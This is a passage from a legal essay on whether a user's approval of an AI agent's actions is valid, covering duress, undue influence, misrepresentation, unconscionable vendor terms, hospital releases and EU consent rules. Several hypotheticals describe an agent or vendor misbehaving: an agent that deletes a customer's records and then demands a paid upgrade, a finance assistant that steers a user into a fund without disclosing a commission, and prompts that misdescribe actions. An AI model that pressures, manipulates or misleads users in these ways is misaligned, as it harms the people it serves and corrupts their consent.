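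The political philosopher Alan Wertheimer discussed moral baselines like this in *Coercion* (1987). In one of his examples, a passerby finds an injured driver on a deserted road and will call an ambulance only if the driver pays $100. This is coercive because the passerby ought to call one anyway. In another, a man offers to save an investor from a stock-market loss in return for 15 percent of the amount saved. He has no duty to help for free, so he isn't coercing the investor.

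Kostritsky objects that people often disagree about what someone ought to do. In another of Nozick's examples, a drug dealer tells a regular customer that he will keep supplying him only if the customer beats somebody up. Nozick thinks this isn't coercion, because nobody has a duty to supply illegal drugs. Wertheimer is less sure, since the dealer may owe his customer something within their relationship. Kostritsky thinks the Restatement is little better, because its terms are so vague that courts reach opposite results on similar facts. She wants judges to openly consider the consequences of their rulings. For example, they should be reluctant to find duress if the person claiming it would lose the underlying dispute anyway.

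Her criticism of the will theory is convincing. She is also right that moral baselines don't settle the hardest cases, but contracts and property rights provide a fairly clear baseline in many others. If Alyeska had admitted the debt, Totem was entitled to be paid, whatever the ethics of hard bargaining. A user can often judge a vendor's demand the same way, by asking whether the vendor is withholding something it already owes.

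Kiener and Patterson argue that someone who obtains consent through improper pressure disqualifies themselves from relying on it. What counts as improper depends on the relationship. Businesses may bargain hard with each other, employers and businesses selling to consumers must take more care, and a trustee may put almost no pressure on a beneficiary. Applying this standard still requires judgement, but it helps to explain why pressure that is acceptable from a supplier can be unacceptable from an adviser.

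### Four kinds of pressure on users

Vendors usually offer take-it-or-leave-it terms. A customer who refuses them ends up where she started, without the product, and can often go to a competitor. The vendor has only threatened not to deal with her, so this isn't duress, even if the terms are harsh. A court may still refuse to enforce unfair terms on other grounds. Her position is stronger if the vendor already owes her a service. If she has paid for a year and the vendor threatens after four months to cut her off unless she accepts a new liability clause, it is threatening to break a contract, as in *Austin*. But if the contract lets the vendor end the service at a month's notice, her case is closer to the travel agency's.

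A half-finished task creates a different kind of pressure. Suppose an agent is moving a company's customer records to a new system, and halfway through it asks to use an administrator's account. If the user refuses, the records will be split between the two systems and neither will work properly. She may feel that she has no choice, but bad circumstances alone don't amount to duress. According to Wertheimer, this is because people in trouble need to be able to make decisions that others can rely on. A cancer patient has only unpleasant options, but she would be much worse off if no surgeon could act on her consent. The user likewise needs to be able to let the agent finish.

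It matters who caused the problem. Elhauge, a law professor, distinguishes contrived threats from uncontrived warnings. If the agent runs into an unexpected obstacle and accurately tells the user what will happen if it stops, that is a warning. If the vendor designed the agent to start a job included in the price, delete the original records and then ask for a paid upgrade, the request would be much more like a contrived threat.

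*The Cenk K*, a 2012 English case that Lord Hodge discusses, involved similar conduct. Shipowners broke a contract to carry scrap metal to China but promised a substitute ship and full compensation, so their customers didn't look for another ship. When time was running out, the owners offered the substitute only if the customers gave up their claims for the losses. The arbitrators found duress, and the judge upheld their decision.

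A vendor might also exploit an emergency that it didn't cause. Kiener and Patterson imagine a supplier who demands five times the usual price for a part that a manufacturer urgently needs. They think this is coercion because both options are so bad, even if refusing would be reasonable. Courts would probably hesitate to agree if the supplier had no duty to sell. Lord Hodge mentions a 1903 case in which a court drastically reduced the price that a tug captain had charged a ship in an emergency, but he notes that the decision may depend on special rules about rescues at sea. A user whose agent stops at a bad moment probably can't rely on that case.

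An employer that requires its staff to use an agent is mostly deciding how they should do their jobs. In most of the United States it can generally dismiss someone who refuses, so threatening to do so isn't usually improper. The threat may be improper if the employer uses it to get something unrelated to the work. Kostritsky compares a 1966 Nebraska case, in which an employer threatened to fire a man unless he gave up valuable stock rights, with a 1987 Missouri case, in which an employee had to choose between dismissal and resigning with reduced severance pay. The Nebraska court found evidence of duress and the Missouri court didn't. Some commentators explain such differences by whether the employer sought a collateral benefit.

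Lord Hodge also describes a 1988 Ontario case that would worry an employer trying to make its staff cover an agent's losses. A manager at an investment firm confronted an employee without warning and made him sign a contract to pay off a client's debt to the firm. The employee had good reason to fear for his job and no chance to consult a lawyer. The court would have found economic duress if his later conduct hadn't affirmed the contract.

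A vendor comes closest to duress if it withholds the user's own data until she gives its agent wider access. Suppose a small firm keeps its accounts with a vendor, and just before a tax deadline the vendor refuses to let the firm export them unless the vendor's agent can read all staff email. Long before English courts recognised economic duress in the 1970s, they let people recover money they had paid to get their own goods back. Kostritsky cites an American case in which a lawyer refused to hand over company papers needed to complete a sale. The court found no reasonable alternative to settling his fee, because without the papers the buyer might have sued the company's stockholders.

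The firm would need a right to its data, under the contract or by law. Otherwise the vendor may only be declining to provide an extra service. A recent backup would also weaken the firm's case, because it would give the firm a reasonable alternative. If the firm has a right to the data and no backup, it has a good argument that its permission to read the email is voidable. It should still object quickly, because the Ontario employee lost his case through what he did after signing. The customers in *The Cenk K* made clear that they were accepting under protest. A user can't easily do that by clicking "Allow", so she should also write to the vendor.

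### Advice from a trusted agent

Undue influence doesn't require a threat. Section 177 of the Restatement, which ICLE quotes, defines it as "unfair persuasion" of someone who is under the persuader's domination, or who is justified by their relationship in assuming that the persuader won't act against her welfare. Courts sometimes presume undue influence in relationships of trust. According to Roach's *Card and James' Business Law* (2016), English courts do so only if the transaction calls for an explanation, though the transaction needn't be obviously bad for the weaker party.

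Successful persuasion isn't necessarily unfair. People follow agents' advice, as the analysts in Anthropic's trial did, but the agent in that trial was recommending defensible choices. It is also awkward to accuse software of exploiting someone's trust, so a court would have to look at the vendor that designed the agent and benefited from its advice.

A stronger case would be a woman who has confided in a personal-finance assistant for months. It urges her to approve moving her savings into a fund, without mentioning that the fund pays the vendor a commission. If a human adviser did this, Kiener and Patterson would say that even mild persuasion could disqualify him from relying on her consent. But she would struggle to show that she had that kind of relationship with the vendor, whose terms probably deny it. A legal duty of loyalty for vendors, which Stanford HAI has proposed, would make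 her claim much easier to establish. A company using an agent for routine office work has a weaker claim, because courts expect businesses to look after their own interests.

### When the agent's description is wrong

Misrepresentation is likely to matter more often than pressure, since users depend on the agent to tell them what it is about to do. Under § 164 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a person can void a contract if the other party's false statement induced her to agree and she was justified in relying on it. The statement must be fraudulent or material. A statement is material, roughly, if it would be likely to lead a reasonable person to agree. An honest mistake can be enough, so the user doesn't have to prove that the agent, or the company behind it, meant to deceive her.

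Tort law has a similar rule. Under § 892B of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, consent doesn't cover an unexpected harm if the person was substantially mistaken about what would happen and the other party knew of the mistake or caused it by a misrepresentation.

If a prompt reads "Delete 14 temporary files?" and the command deletes a customer database, the user hardly needs the law of misrepresentation, because she approved deleting only temporary files. She needs it more when the agent describes the action correctly but gives a false reason. Suppose the prompt reads "The client has asked for a $2,000 refund. Send it?" but the client has asked for nothing. The user has approved exactly the payment that the agent makes, and only the false reason makes her approval defective.

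Under § 172 of the contracts Restatement, a user's carelessness in failing to discover the truth doesn't defeat her claim unless it amounts to a failure to act in good faith and by reasonable standards of fair dealing. If a prompt shows a summary above the raw command, an accountant who can't read the command is surely justified in relying on the summary. A programmer who can read it has a weaker case but may still win.

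A vendor could also argue that the agent works for the user, so its description of the action comes from her own tool and is not a statement by the vendor. This argument may succeed when the user is in a dispute with a bank or a seller that had nothing to do with the prompt. It is less convincing when the vendor relies on her approval in its own defence, because the vendor supplied the software that wrote the prompt and can't fairly use her approval while denying responsibility for what the prompt said.

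Omissions are harder to judge than false statements. A prompt to run "python3 setup.py" isn't false, even if the script wipes a disk. Under § 161, silence can count as a false statement, for example when a party knows that something it has already said will mislead without a further fact, or when a relationship of trust entitles the other person to know the fact. These rules depend heavily on what a party knows, and it isn't clear when a vendor counts as knowing information in its system, particularly if no employee has looked at it.

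### The bookkeeper's options

The bookkeeper's employer can't recover the $18,400 by claiming duress. Nobody threatened her, and the employer removed the manual payment screen itself, so it has little basis for complaining to the vendor or the bank that she had no other way to pay. She could also have refused the batch, though a few payments would probably have been late. Claiming undue influence wouldn't help either, because the agent asked her to approve the batch but didn't urge her to.

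The thief made a false statement, so the employer has a good claim against him if he can be found. The bank didn't know about the fraud, and Article 4A probably leaves the loss with the employer. The claim against the vendor is harder because its prompt, "Run payment batch?", contained no false statement. The claim would be much stronger if the prompt had been "Pay verified suppliers?" Instead, the employer has to argue that the prompt was misleading without a warning about the changed account, and that the vendor knew of the change because its software had the data. If that argument succeeds, the vendor can't treat the click as valid approval of that payment. But the employer still needs a separate ground for challenging the vendor's liability clause, because the clause comes from an earlier agreement that the prompt didn't induce.

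The bookkeeper herself may need to rely on the law of duress if her employer threatens to fire her unless she signs a promise to repay the money. She would then be in a similar position to the Ontario employee, and should object promptly rather than start paying.

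## Standard terms that make the user answer for the agent

A clause in the vendor's terms makes the bookkeeper's employer solely responsible for every approved action, so the employer has to challenge that clause to avoid bearing the loss. The employer would usually argue that the clause is unconscionable, meaning roughly that one side had no real choice about it and that it is very unfair. Unlike duress, unconscionability doesn't require a threat, and a court that finds it can remove the clause and leave the rest of the contract in force.

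### Responsibility clauses in current terms

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which cover the Claude apps for individuals, make the user "responsible for all Inputs you submit to our Services and all Actions". Actions are what Claude does on the user's behalf, such as operating software. The user acknowledges that Actions may not "operate as you intended" and agrees not to rely on them without independently confirming their accuracy. This is sensible advice for an answer, which the user can check before using it, but it is harder to follow for an action, which may be over before there is anything to check.

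The same terms cap Anthropic's total liability at $100 or the fees the user paid in the previous six months, whichever is greater, so someone who pays $20 a month could recover at most $120. The cap applies only as far as the law permits. Users also agree to indemnify Anthropic (cover its losses and legal costs) for claims related to their use of the service.

OpenAI has similar clauses. In May 2026 ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, recorded one that makes the user "solely responsible for the actions you take using Apps", which are connections to outside services. In autumn 2026 OpenAI added a section on agents. According to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Service Terms*, an automated summary, users must give their agents clear instructions, set limits and monitor them, and are liable for the transactions the agents make. Business customers must take disputes to arbitration and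 can recover no more than they paid in the past twelve months, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*. ConductAtlas reports that individuals must also arbitrate unless they opt out in writing within 30 days of opening an account.

A customer would struggle to find better terms elsewhere. Loyal Agents, a project that wants vendors to accept duties of loyalty, compared the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026. All four put the risk on the user, and paying for a subscription made no material difference. Google capped its liability at the greater of $200 or twelve months' fees, and xAI at the greater of $100 or the fees paid. OpenAI's business terms also state that the company and its customer "are not legal partners or agents". This contradicts the theory that a provider could be its customer's legal agent, though under the Restatement of Agency the label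 that parties give their relationship doesn't settle the matter.

These clauses can make a user "responsible" both for harm to other people and for her own losses. If she tells an agent to send a defamatory email, she should answer to the person it defames, and few people would object to a term that makes this clear. But a vendor can also rely on the clause when she complains that its software caused her loss. Most of the argument about fairness concerns this second use.

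### A stereo on installments

In the leading American case, Ora Lee Williams bought household goods on installments from the Walker-Thomas Furniture Company in Washington, D.C., between 1957 and 1962. The store owned each item until she had paid for it, and an obscure clause spread every payment across all the items she still owed money on. For example, if a customer owed $100 on a table and $300 on a bed, a $40 payment put $10 toward the table and $30 toward the bed. Williams would therefore owe something on every item until she had paid for all of them, and if she fell behind after a new purchase, the store could repossess the earlier ones too.

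By April 1962 Williams owed only $164. The store then sold her a stereo for $514.95, although it knew she was supporting herself and seven children on $218 a month from the government. She soon missed a payment, and the store tried to take back everything she had bought since December 1957. By then she had paid about $1,400 of the $1,800 total.

A local appeals court condemned the store's conduct but thought it had no power to help her. In the D.C. Circuit's *Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture Co.* (1965), Judge Skelly Wright held that courts can refuse to enforce an unconscionable contract. He wrote that unconscionability generally includes "an absence of meaningful choice" for one party, together with terms that unreasonably favor the other. Whether a customer had a meaningful choice depends on all the circumstances, including each side's bargaining power and whether she had a reasonable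 chance to understand the terms.

Wright accepted that someone who signs without knowing the terms ordinarily takes the risk of a bad deal. But if she has little real choice and little or no knowledge of the terms, and the contract is commercially unreasonable, he thought she had hardly consented to all of it, even by the objective standard. He left open whether Williams's contract was unconscionable and sent the case back because the lower courts had made no findings on the point.

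The Uniform Commercial Code gives courts the same power by statute. *Section 2-302*, the Massachusetts Legislature's version, lets a court that finds a clause unconscionable refuse to enforce the contract, enforce it without the clause, or limit how the clause applies. The court must judge the clause as of when the parties made the contract, so a large loss later doesn't prove the clause was unfair. The section is part of the law on sales of goods, but courts apply the same principle to services and software.

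According to the official comment, which the D.C. Council (1963) publishes with its own version of the rule, the aim is to prevent "oppression and unfair surprise", not to disturb the allocation of risks just because one side had more bargaining power. A small customer therefore can't defeat a clause merely by pointing to the vendor's size. This is consistent with *Williams*, where unequal power was only evidence that the customer lacked a choice.

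One of the comment's examples is a 1937 Utah case about a contract for a shipment of catsup, which set a time limit for complaints. The court held that the limit didn't apply to defects the buyer could discover only with a microscope, but left it in place for ordinary defects that the buyer could have noticed in time. A court could treat a responsibility clause the same way and make the user answer for an agent's mistakes that the prompt revealed, but not for those it hid.

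### California's sliding scale

Courts call unfairness in how the parties made a contract procedural unconscionability, and unfairness in its terms substantive unconscionability. Most American courts require both to find a contract unconscionable. According to *Sliding Scales of Justice?*, an article in the California Law Review, some of them require a fixed degree of each, while a growing majority let a large amount of one make up for a small amount of the other.

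California's version comes from the California Supreme Court's *Armendariz v. Foundation Health Psychcare Services, Inc.* (2000). Former employees sued over their dismissal, and the employer tried to send the case to arbitration under an agreement it had required them to sign. The agreement covered the employees' claims but not the employer's, and it limited the employees' recovery to lost wages. The court refused to enforce it. Mondaq's *California Supreme Court Permits Mandatory Arbitration Of Employment Discrimination And Wrongful Termination* presented the ruling as good news for employers, who could still require arbitration as long as it bound both sides and left employees' statutory rights intact. But an employer with superior bargaining power couldn't make employees arbitrate their claims while it took its own to court, unless it had a reasonable business justification.

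The court returned to the subject in February 2026 in *Fuentes v. Empire Nissan, Inc*. Evangelina Yanez Fuentes had applied for a job at a car dealership, which gave her five minutes to review a packet of documents. Staff told her to hurry because the drug-testing facility was about to close. They said the packet was about her application, her references and a drug test, and didn't mention the arbitration agreement in it. The agreement was a single paragraph of about 900 words, printed in blurry type in roughly three vertical inches, and one sentence was 214 words long. She didn't receive a copy.

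She later signed two confidentiality agreements, which appeared to let the dealership take her to court. After about two and a half years in the job, she went on leave for cancer treatment. A year later, she asked for a short extension, and the dealership dismissed her. She sued, and the dealership asked for arbitration.

The trial judge found a very high degree of procedural unconscionability and a low to moderate degree of substantive unconscionability, and counted the tiny print toward both. The Supreme Court held that this was a mistake. Print that is hard to read adds to the surprise, which is procedural, but it does not make a fair term unfair. Because of how the dealership had obtained her signature, however, even slightly unfair terms might make the agreement unenforceable under the sliding scale. The court held that judges must closely scrutinize the terms of a contract like this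 one and read anything ambiguous against the party that wrote it.

The court didn't decide whether the agreement was unconscionable. The answer depended largely on whether the confidentiality agreements let the dealership sue in court while Fuentes had to arbitrate, and the court sent that question back to the trial judge. It also left open whether a person can assent to a document she can barely read. GMSR, a law firm that tracks the court's cases, lists six justices in the majority and one dissenter, Chief Justice Guerrero. She agreed with the majority about the print, but thought the confidentiality agreements plainly didn't give the dealership a right to go to court. In her view, the majority had sent the case back over points that Fuentes hadn't raised.

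*Fuentes* is partly reassuring for vendors of agents. Anthropic prints its liability cap in capitals and says this is to make sure the user sees it. This removes much of the surprise, so a customer would have to show that the cap itself was considerably more unfair than if it had been hidden. But the ruling also means a vendor can't hurry people through a sign-up screen and then expect a court to read its terms generously.

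### An arbitration that cost most of a year's income

David Heller delivered food in Toronto through Uber's app. To start work, he had to click "I agree" twice on a standard contract of about 14 pages. It required him to take any dispute to mediation and then arbitration in the Netherlands, under the rules of the International Chamber of Commerce. The contract gave no information about the fees, which were about US$14,500, excluding legal and travel costs. He earned between C$400 and C$600 a week. In 2017 he brought a class action in Ontario, arguing that drivers were employees, and Uber asked the court to halt it.

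Seven of the nine judges in the Supreme Court of Canada's *Uber Technologies Inc. v. Heller* (2020) held that Uber's arbitration clause was unconscionable. They first rejected Uber's argument that an arbitrator should decide whether the clause was valid. Canadian courts normally leave that question to the arbitrator, but Heller would have had to pay the arbitration fees to get an answer, so there was a real prospect that nobody would ever decide it.

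The majority's test requires both inequality of bargaining power and an improvident bargain. Bargaining power is unequal if one party can't adequately protect its own interests when making the contract. A bargain is improvident if it unduly benefits the stronger party or unduly harms the weaker one. Inequality can arise because someone is desperate, like a captain who needs a rescue at sea, or because only one side could realistically understand what the terms involved. Heller was in the second position, because even if he had read every word, he would have had no reason to suspect that a reference to the Chamber's rules would cost him US$14,500.

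Uber wanted a stricter test that would have required a grossly unfair deal, an overwhelming imbalance of power, a lack of independent advice, and proof that the stronger party knowingly took advantage. The majority rejected this test because a person is just as badly off if the exploitation is accidental. This matters for online terms because a company that never meets its customers can hardly know which of them are vulnerable.

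Justice Brown agreed that the clause was invalid but thought the majority had stretched unconscionability much too far. He would have relied on the older public policy rule that a contract can't shut someone out of every fair means of resolving a dispute. He wrote that Heller had, in effect, agreed not to arbitrate. Justice Côté dissented. She put more weight on the freedom to make binding agreements, and would have sent the case to arbitration if Uber advanced the money to start it. She thought the majority had set the bar for inequality "so low as to be practically meaningless" for standard-form contracts.

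A comment in the Harvard Law Review, *Uber Technologies Inc. v. Heller*, finds some merit in both of them. The majority had cited *Williams* to show that American courts already linked standard forms with unconscionability. The comment argues that American states differ widely, and that few courts would find a contract procedurally unconscionable only because it was a standard form. Many look for something more, such as economic pressure or too little time to read.

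Côté's solution would have been fair to Heller, but drivers who couldn't afford to argue about the fee would still have faced the clause. Brown's approach is more predictable than the majority's, and probably explains this case better. It would help an agent's user less, because a responsibility clause lets her bring a claim but removes most of what she could claim for. In practice, though, a $100 cap might come close to what Brown's rule forbids if bringing the case costs more than $100.

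### The European unfairness test

Under the European Union's 1993 Directive 93/13/EEC, how the consumer came to agree matters much less. As Rieländer (2025) explains in *Policing Consumer Contract Terms under US and EU Law*, Article 3 makes a term unfair if the parties didn't individually negotiate it and, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance in their rights and obligations to the consumer's detriment. The consumer doesn't have to show that she was desperate, hurried or confused. A business that claims it individually negotiated one of its standard terms has to prove it.

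A court looks for an imbalance by comparing the term with the rules of national law that would apply without it. It may also ask whether a business dealing fairly could reasonably assume that the consumer would have accepted the term in individual negotiations. Rieländer doubts that this question helps much, since judges can only guess at the answer, and a consumer who doesn't know her legal rights might well have agreed to give them up. As a guide only, an annex lists terms that are often unfair, including some that inappropriately limit a consumer's rights when the business performs badly. The directive normally doesn't let courts review the price or the main subject of the contract if the wording is plain.

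An unfair term doesn't bind the consumer, and the EU's Court of Justice has held that national courts should generally leave it out rather than rewrite it. A vendor therefore can't count on a judge to narrow an excessive clause, as an American court may do. This gives the vendor more reason to write a moderate one. Consumer organizations can also sue to stop a business from using an unfair term, which partly answers McCoy's complaint that American protections depend on customers who can afford to litigate.

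The directive protects only consumers. Anthropic has separate terms for consumers in the European Economic Area and Switzerland, whom it defines as people acting "wholly or mainly outside" their trade or profession. German law also lets courts review standard terms in contracts between businesses.

### One clause and two customers

Suppose a vendor's terms include the clause from the bookkeeper's case. A woman who pays $20 a month for the product gets a prompt reading "Pay this month's rent, $3,000?" and approves it. Because of a fault in the vendor's software, the agent takes the account number from an old record and pays her previous landlord. Nothing on the screen could have warned her. A design firm with five employees uses the same product and loses $3,000 in the same way.

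In an American court, the woman could easily show some procedural unconscionability, since she couldn't negotiate and competing products had similar terms. But the clause was short and clear, nobody rushed her, and she could have paid her rent without an agent, so under California's sliding scale she would need fairly strong evidence that the clause was unfair. Her best argument is that it makes her pay for a fault that only the vendor could have found or fixed. However, American courts often enforce terms that limit a company's liability for ordinary carelessness, especially when the service is cheap. She would have a reasonable chance in California, particularly if the judge could limit the clause instead of striking it out, and a weaker chance in states that require a fixed degree of both elements.

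The design firm would probably lose. Courts expect a business to read its contracts, and the official comment says they should not reallocate risks merely because the other side had more bargaining power. A firm of five people may have no lawyer and no more influence over the vendor than the woman has, but it would have to prove this, and many judges would be unsympathetic.

The woman and the firm would both do better under *Heller*. The woman could understand the words "solely responsible", but she had no reason to think they covered a fault the prompt concealed, much as Heller couldn't see the fee behind the reference to the rules. The majority treats terms as unfair if a weaker party didn't understand them and they defeat her reasonable expectations, and most people would expect a payment tool to pay the right person. The firm could use the same argument because the Canadian doctrine isn't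 limited to consumers. It would have to overcome the majority's remark that sophisticated businesses may be familiar with their industry's standard forms, but a design firm probably isn't familiar with those for AI agents.

Under the European directive, the woman has a strong case. Without the clause, national law would normally give her some remedy against a business whose faulty service lost her money, and the clause removes that remedy without giving her anything in return. She bought a tool for paying bills, and who bears the loss when it malfunctions is a separate matter. That answers an argument the vendor might make, that the clause describes the main subject of the contract, a service in which the user makes the decisions. The directive does not protect the firm, so it has to rely on national law, which could help it in Germany.

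Rieländer wants to extend both the European rules and the American consumer Restatement to small and medium-sized businesses. This example supports that proposal, because the firm had no better chance than the woman to negotiate the clause or detect the fault. The only relevant difference between them is the purpose of the payment.

### Why vendors use these terms

Standard terms save money because a company with millions of customers can't negotiate with each of them, and Rieländer accepts that the savings should lead to lower prices. Shifting risk to the customer can lower prices too. Suppose an agent has a million customers, and every year faults in the software cost 100 of them $18,000 each. The total is $1.8 million, so a vendor that covered these losses would have to charge each customer about $1.80 more a year.

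That is a small amount, but losses from agents are hard to predict, and a few could be enormous. A vendor doesn't know whether a $20 subscription gives its agent access to an account holding $50 or $5 million. The customer does, and can keep the agent away from the larger account or buy insurance. If the vendor covered everyone's losses, people who use an agent to sort photos would also be paying for the risks of people who use one to move money. Anthropic states in its terms that it wouldn't offer the service without the limits on its liability.

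Defenders of standard terms add that competition protects customers who can't negotiate. Shops compete on the price of milk, for example, even though customers don't haggle over it. The Harvard comment quotes the law professor Russell Korobkin, who wrote in 2003 that courts suspicious of take-it-or-leave-it contracts misunderstand "how the market disciplines sellers". But Korobkin himself argues that this discipline works only for the features that buyers consider when they choose.

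The software study by Bakos and colleagues suggests that few buyers take liability clauses into account, and the main reply to the economic defense builds on this finding. Rieländer argues that if customers compare only prices, a company that offers generous terms has higher costs and gains nothing in return, so competition pushes every company toward worse terms. In the example above, suppose that a fix costing 50 cents per customer would prevent half of the losses, saving customers an average of 90 cents each. The fix is worth making, but a vendor that bears none of the losses saves 50 cents per customer by leaving the fault alone.

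Vendors do have other reasons to fix faults. A deleted database can make the news and drive customers away, and large companies may be able to negotiate better terms. The similarity of the four vendors' consumer terms doesn't show whether the clauses are efficient or just save the vendors money, because competitors might copy one another's clauses in either case.

The economic defense seems strongest for losses that depend on what the customer chose to do, such as connecting an agent to her main bank account. It is much weaker for losses caused by faults in the vendor's software that she cannot see or guard against. A clause that covers "every approved action" applies to both kinds of loss, which is the best reason for a court to limit the clause instead of enforcing or rejecting it as a whole.

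### What happens after a court strikes the clause

In American law, unconscionability is generally only a defense. As the *Sales and Leases Outline* explains, courts generally can't award damages for a company's use of an unconscionable clause. If the vendor sues a customer to make her cover its losses, she can defeat the claim by getting a court to strike the indemnity. But if she wants the vendor to compensate her, even with the responsibility clause struck, she still has to prove that the vendor broke the contract or was negligent, and that this caused her loss.

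Even if she persuades a court to strike the responsibility clause, other clauses may defeat her claim or limit what she recovers. Terms like Anthropic's also cap damages and provide the service "as is", which excludes most implied promises about its quality. She might win and still recover only $120. A negligence claim may not help, because the cap covers negligence too, and in many states tort law doesn't compensate purely financial losses between parties to a contract.

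The doctrine also does not affect anyone outside the contract. The woman's previous landlord has her $3,000 whether or not the vendor's terms are fair. She can ask for it back, and she probably has a good legal claim to it because she paid by mistake, but that claim is against that landlord. Her present landlord can still demand the rent. A court that strikes a clause changes whether the vendor or the customer bears the loss, but it does not reverse the payment.

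### The clause in the bookkeeper's case

The bookkeeper's employer is in a position much like the design firm's, and it weakened its own case by removing the manual payment screen. Its best hope is that a court will limit the clause, as the Utah court did with the deadline for complaints about catsup. The changed account number was easier to spot than a defect visible only under a microscope, but the prompt gave the bookkeeper no reason to look for it.

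If the court limited the clause, the employer would still have to show that the vendor was at fault for how it designed the prompt. The employer might then recover some or all of the $18,400 from the vendor.

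## How courts treat consent when refusing is not a real option

Duress requires an improper threat and unconscionability requires an unfair bargain, so neither doctrine may help a person who had no good way to refuse. Some other areas of law pay more attention to whether the person had an alternative. Courts have had to decide how much weight to give consent from a patient being admitted to a hospital, a user of the social network where all her friends are, or someone with police officers at her door.

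### Signing a release to get into hospital

In June 1956 Hugo Tunkl entered the UCLA Medical Center, a nonprofit research hospital. To be admitted, he had to sign a form releasing the hospital from liability for its employees' negligence, provided it had chosen them carefully. He later sued over his treatment by two of its doctors, and his widow continued the case after he died. He had been in great pain and under sedation when he signed, but a jury found that he knew or should have known what the form meant. In *Tunkl v. Regents of University of California* (1963), the California Supreme Court therefore had to decide whether such a release is valid even if the patient understands it.

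The court unanimously held that it isn't. A California statute, section 1668 of the Civil Code, forbids contracts that exempt anyone from responsibility for fraud, willful injury or a "violation of law, whether willful or negligent". Earlier courts had disagreed about how far this covered ordinary carelessness, but they agreed that a release couldn't stand if it affected the public interest. The court thought no formula could define the public interest. Instead, it listed six features of the transactions in which courts had refused to enforce releases:

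- The business is of a type generally thought suitable for public regulation.
- It provides a service of great importance to the public, often a practical necessity for some people.
- It offers the service to anyone who wants it, or to anyone who meets set standards.
- Because the service is essential, the business has a decisive advantage in bargaining.
- It uses a standard-form contract and doesn't let customers pay a reasonable extra fee for protection against negligence.
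- The customer's person or property comes under its control, with the risk that it will be careless.

A release can be invalid even if only some of these factors apply, and all of them applied in Tunkl's case. The court wrote that a hospital's admission room "contains no bargaining table", and that someone in his position doesn't really agree to take on the risk. The hospital warned that paying claims would drain money from research. The court answered that patients would still have to prove negligence, so the hospital wasn't guaranteeing that anyone would recover.

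The court struck out only Tunkl's promise not to sue if the doctors treated him negligently. The ruling didn't affect his consent to the treatment, which had entitled them to treat him. Likewise, a user's approval could still authorize an AI agent to act even if a clause that moves the risk to the user is invalid.

### From hospitals to summer camps

California courts have since used these factors to refuse to enforce releases used by a residential landlord, a child-care provider, a car repair shop, an escrow company and a bank. They have enforced releases for gyms, ski resorts, skydiving, scuba diving and many other kinds of recreation, because people can do without these activities. The distinction isn't always easy to follow. One court refused to enforce a release for a boat berth, though few people would call a berth a necessity.

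The distinction can also be harsh. Katie Janeway, a 14-year-old with cerebral palsy and epilepsy, drowned at a city-run summer camp for children with developmental disabilities. Her mother had signed a release. In *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court*, the California Court of Appeal enforced it for ordinary negligence, partly because the camp wasn't a practical necessity for the family. In 2007, the California Supreme Court didn't revisit that point but held that a release for sports or recreation generally can't excuse gross negligence, meaning a lack of even scant care or an extreme departure from ordinary standards. It did so because courts don't want to shelter very bad conduct, even when the person who signed was free to refuse.

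In 2025, the California Supreme Court added another limit that doesn't depend on whether the person had alternatives. Ty Whitehead suffered a brain injury when he hit a pothole on a training ride for a charity event. That morning he had signed a release covering any negligence by the organizers or by the public bodies that provided the roads. The lower courts applied the six factors and dismissed his claim, since nobody needs to go on a charity ride. The Supreme Court reversed in *Whitehead v. City of Oakland*. The six factors are for ordinary negligence under judge-made law, but Whitehead relied on a statutory duty to keep public roads safe. A city can't use a private contract to escape that duty. The court left open whether the same is true of every statutory duty.

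If legislators gave vendors of AI agents specific safety duties, a vendor in California might be unable to avoid those duties through its terms, even if its customers could choose other products. Without such duties, a customer challenging the terms has to rely on the six factors. Most vendors' terms would hold up under those factors, because an agent that sorts photos or books restaurants is more like a gym than a hospital.

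### Freely given consent in European data law

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consent is one of several legal grounds for using personal data. It must be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" (quoted in Elvy, 2024, *Privacy Law's Consent Conundrum*). Under the regulation's preamble, consent isn't free if a person has no genuine choice, or can't refuse or withdraw it without suffering for it. A company that relies on consent must be able to prove that the person consented.

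The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, considered this standard in *Meta Platforms Inc and Others v Bundeskartellamt* (2023). Meta, Facebook's parent company, collected data about what users did on other websites and apps and combined it with their Facebook accounts. Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, ordered Meta to stop doing this without users' consent, and a German court referred the dispute to the Court of Justice.

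According to SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, the court treated Meta's market dominance as an important factor in whether users' consent was valid, because dominance can limit their freedom of choice and create a clear imbalance between them and the company. Dominance didn't automatically invalidate their consent, but Meta would have to prove that they had given it freely.

The court also said that for consent to be free, users must be able to refuse particular uses of their data that the service doesn't need without giving up the service altogether. A user might let Facebook use data about what she does on Facebook but not data about what she does elsewhere, so Meta should ask about the two separately. The company must also offer those who refuse, "if necessary for an appropriate fee, an equivalent alternative" without the data use (quoted by the IAPP, an association of privacy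 professionals).

This requires more than most permission prompts provide. An agent may request access to a user's email to find one invoice, learn her preferences and improve the vendor's products. If she can only allow all three or none, her approval is weak evidence that she agrees to the last two. However, the same court's mention of a fee started a new dispute.

### Consent or pay

Meta had argued that it could show personalized ads on the basis of its contract with users or its own legitimate interests. In October 2023 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, rejected both grounds. The following month Meta gave European users a choice between consenting to personalized ads and paying for a version without ads. The subscription cost up to €12.99 a month, and Meta later offered to cut the price to €5.99, according to Fortune (2024).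 Even the lower price comes to about €72 a year for a service Meta had never charged for.

In April 2024 the EDPB advised that large platforms usually can't obtain valid consent if users' only options are to pay or consent. That November, Meta added a free option with "less personalized" ads. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million because its earlier pay-or-consent model hadn't given users a genuine choice (Euronews, 2026). The Commission acted under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a separate law for the largest platforms, and reserved judgment on the version with the free option.

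Meta changed the design again in June 2025 and January 2026. BEUC, a federation of consumer organizations, argues in *Meta's latest consent-for-ads model still unlawful according to consumer groups’ analysis* (2026) that the January version still breaks three EU laws. BEUC had earlier complained that Meta put the free option later in the process, and that the wording and layout led users to believe they could ignore the later steps. Offering a free option does little to make users' consent voluntary if they don't notice it.

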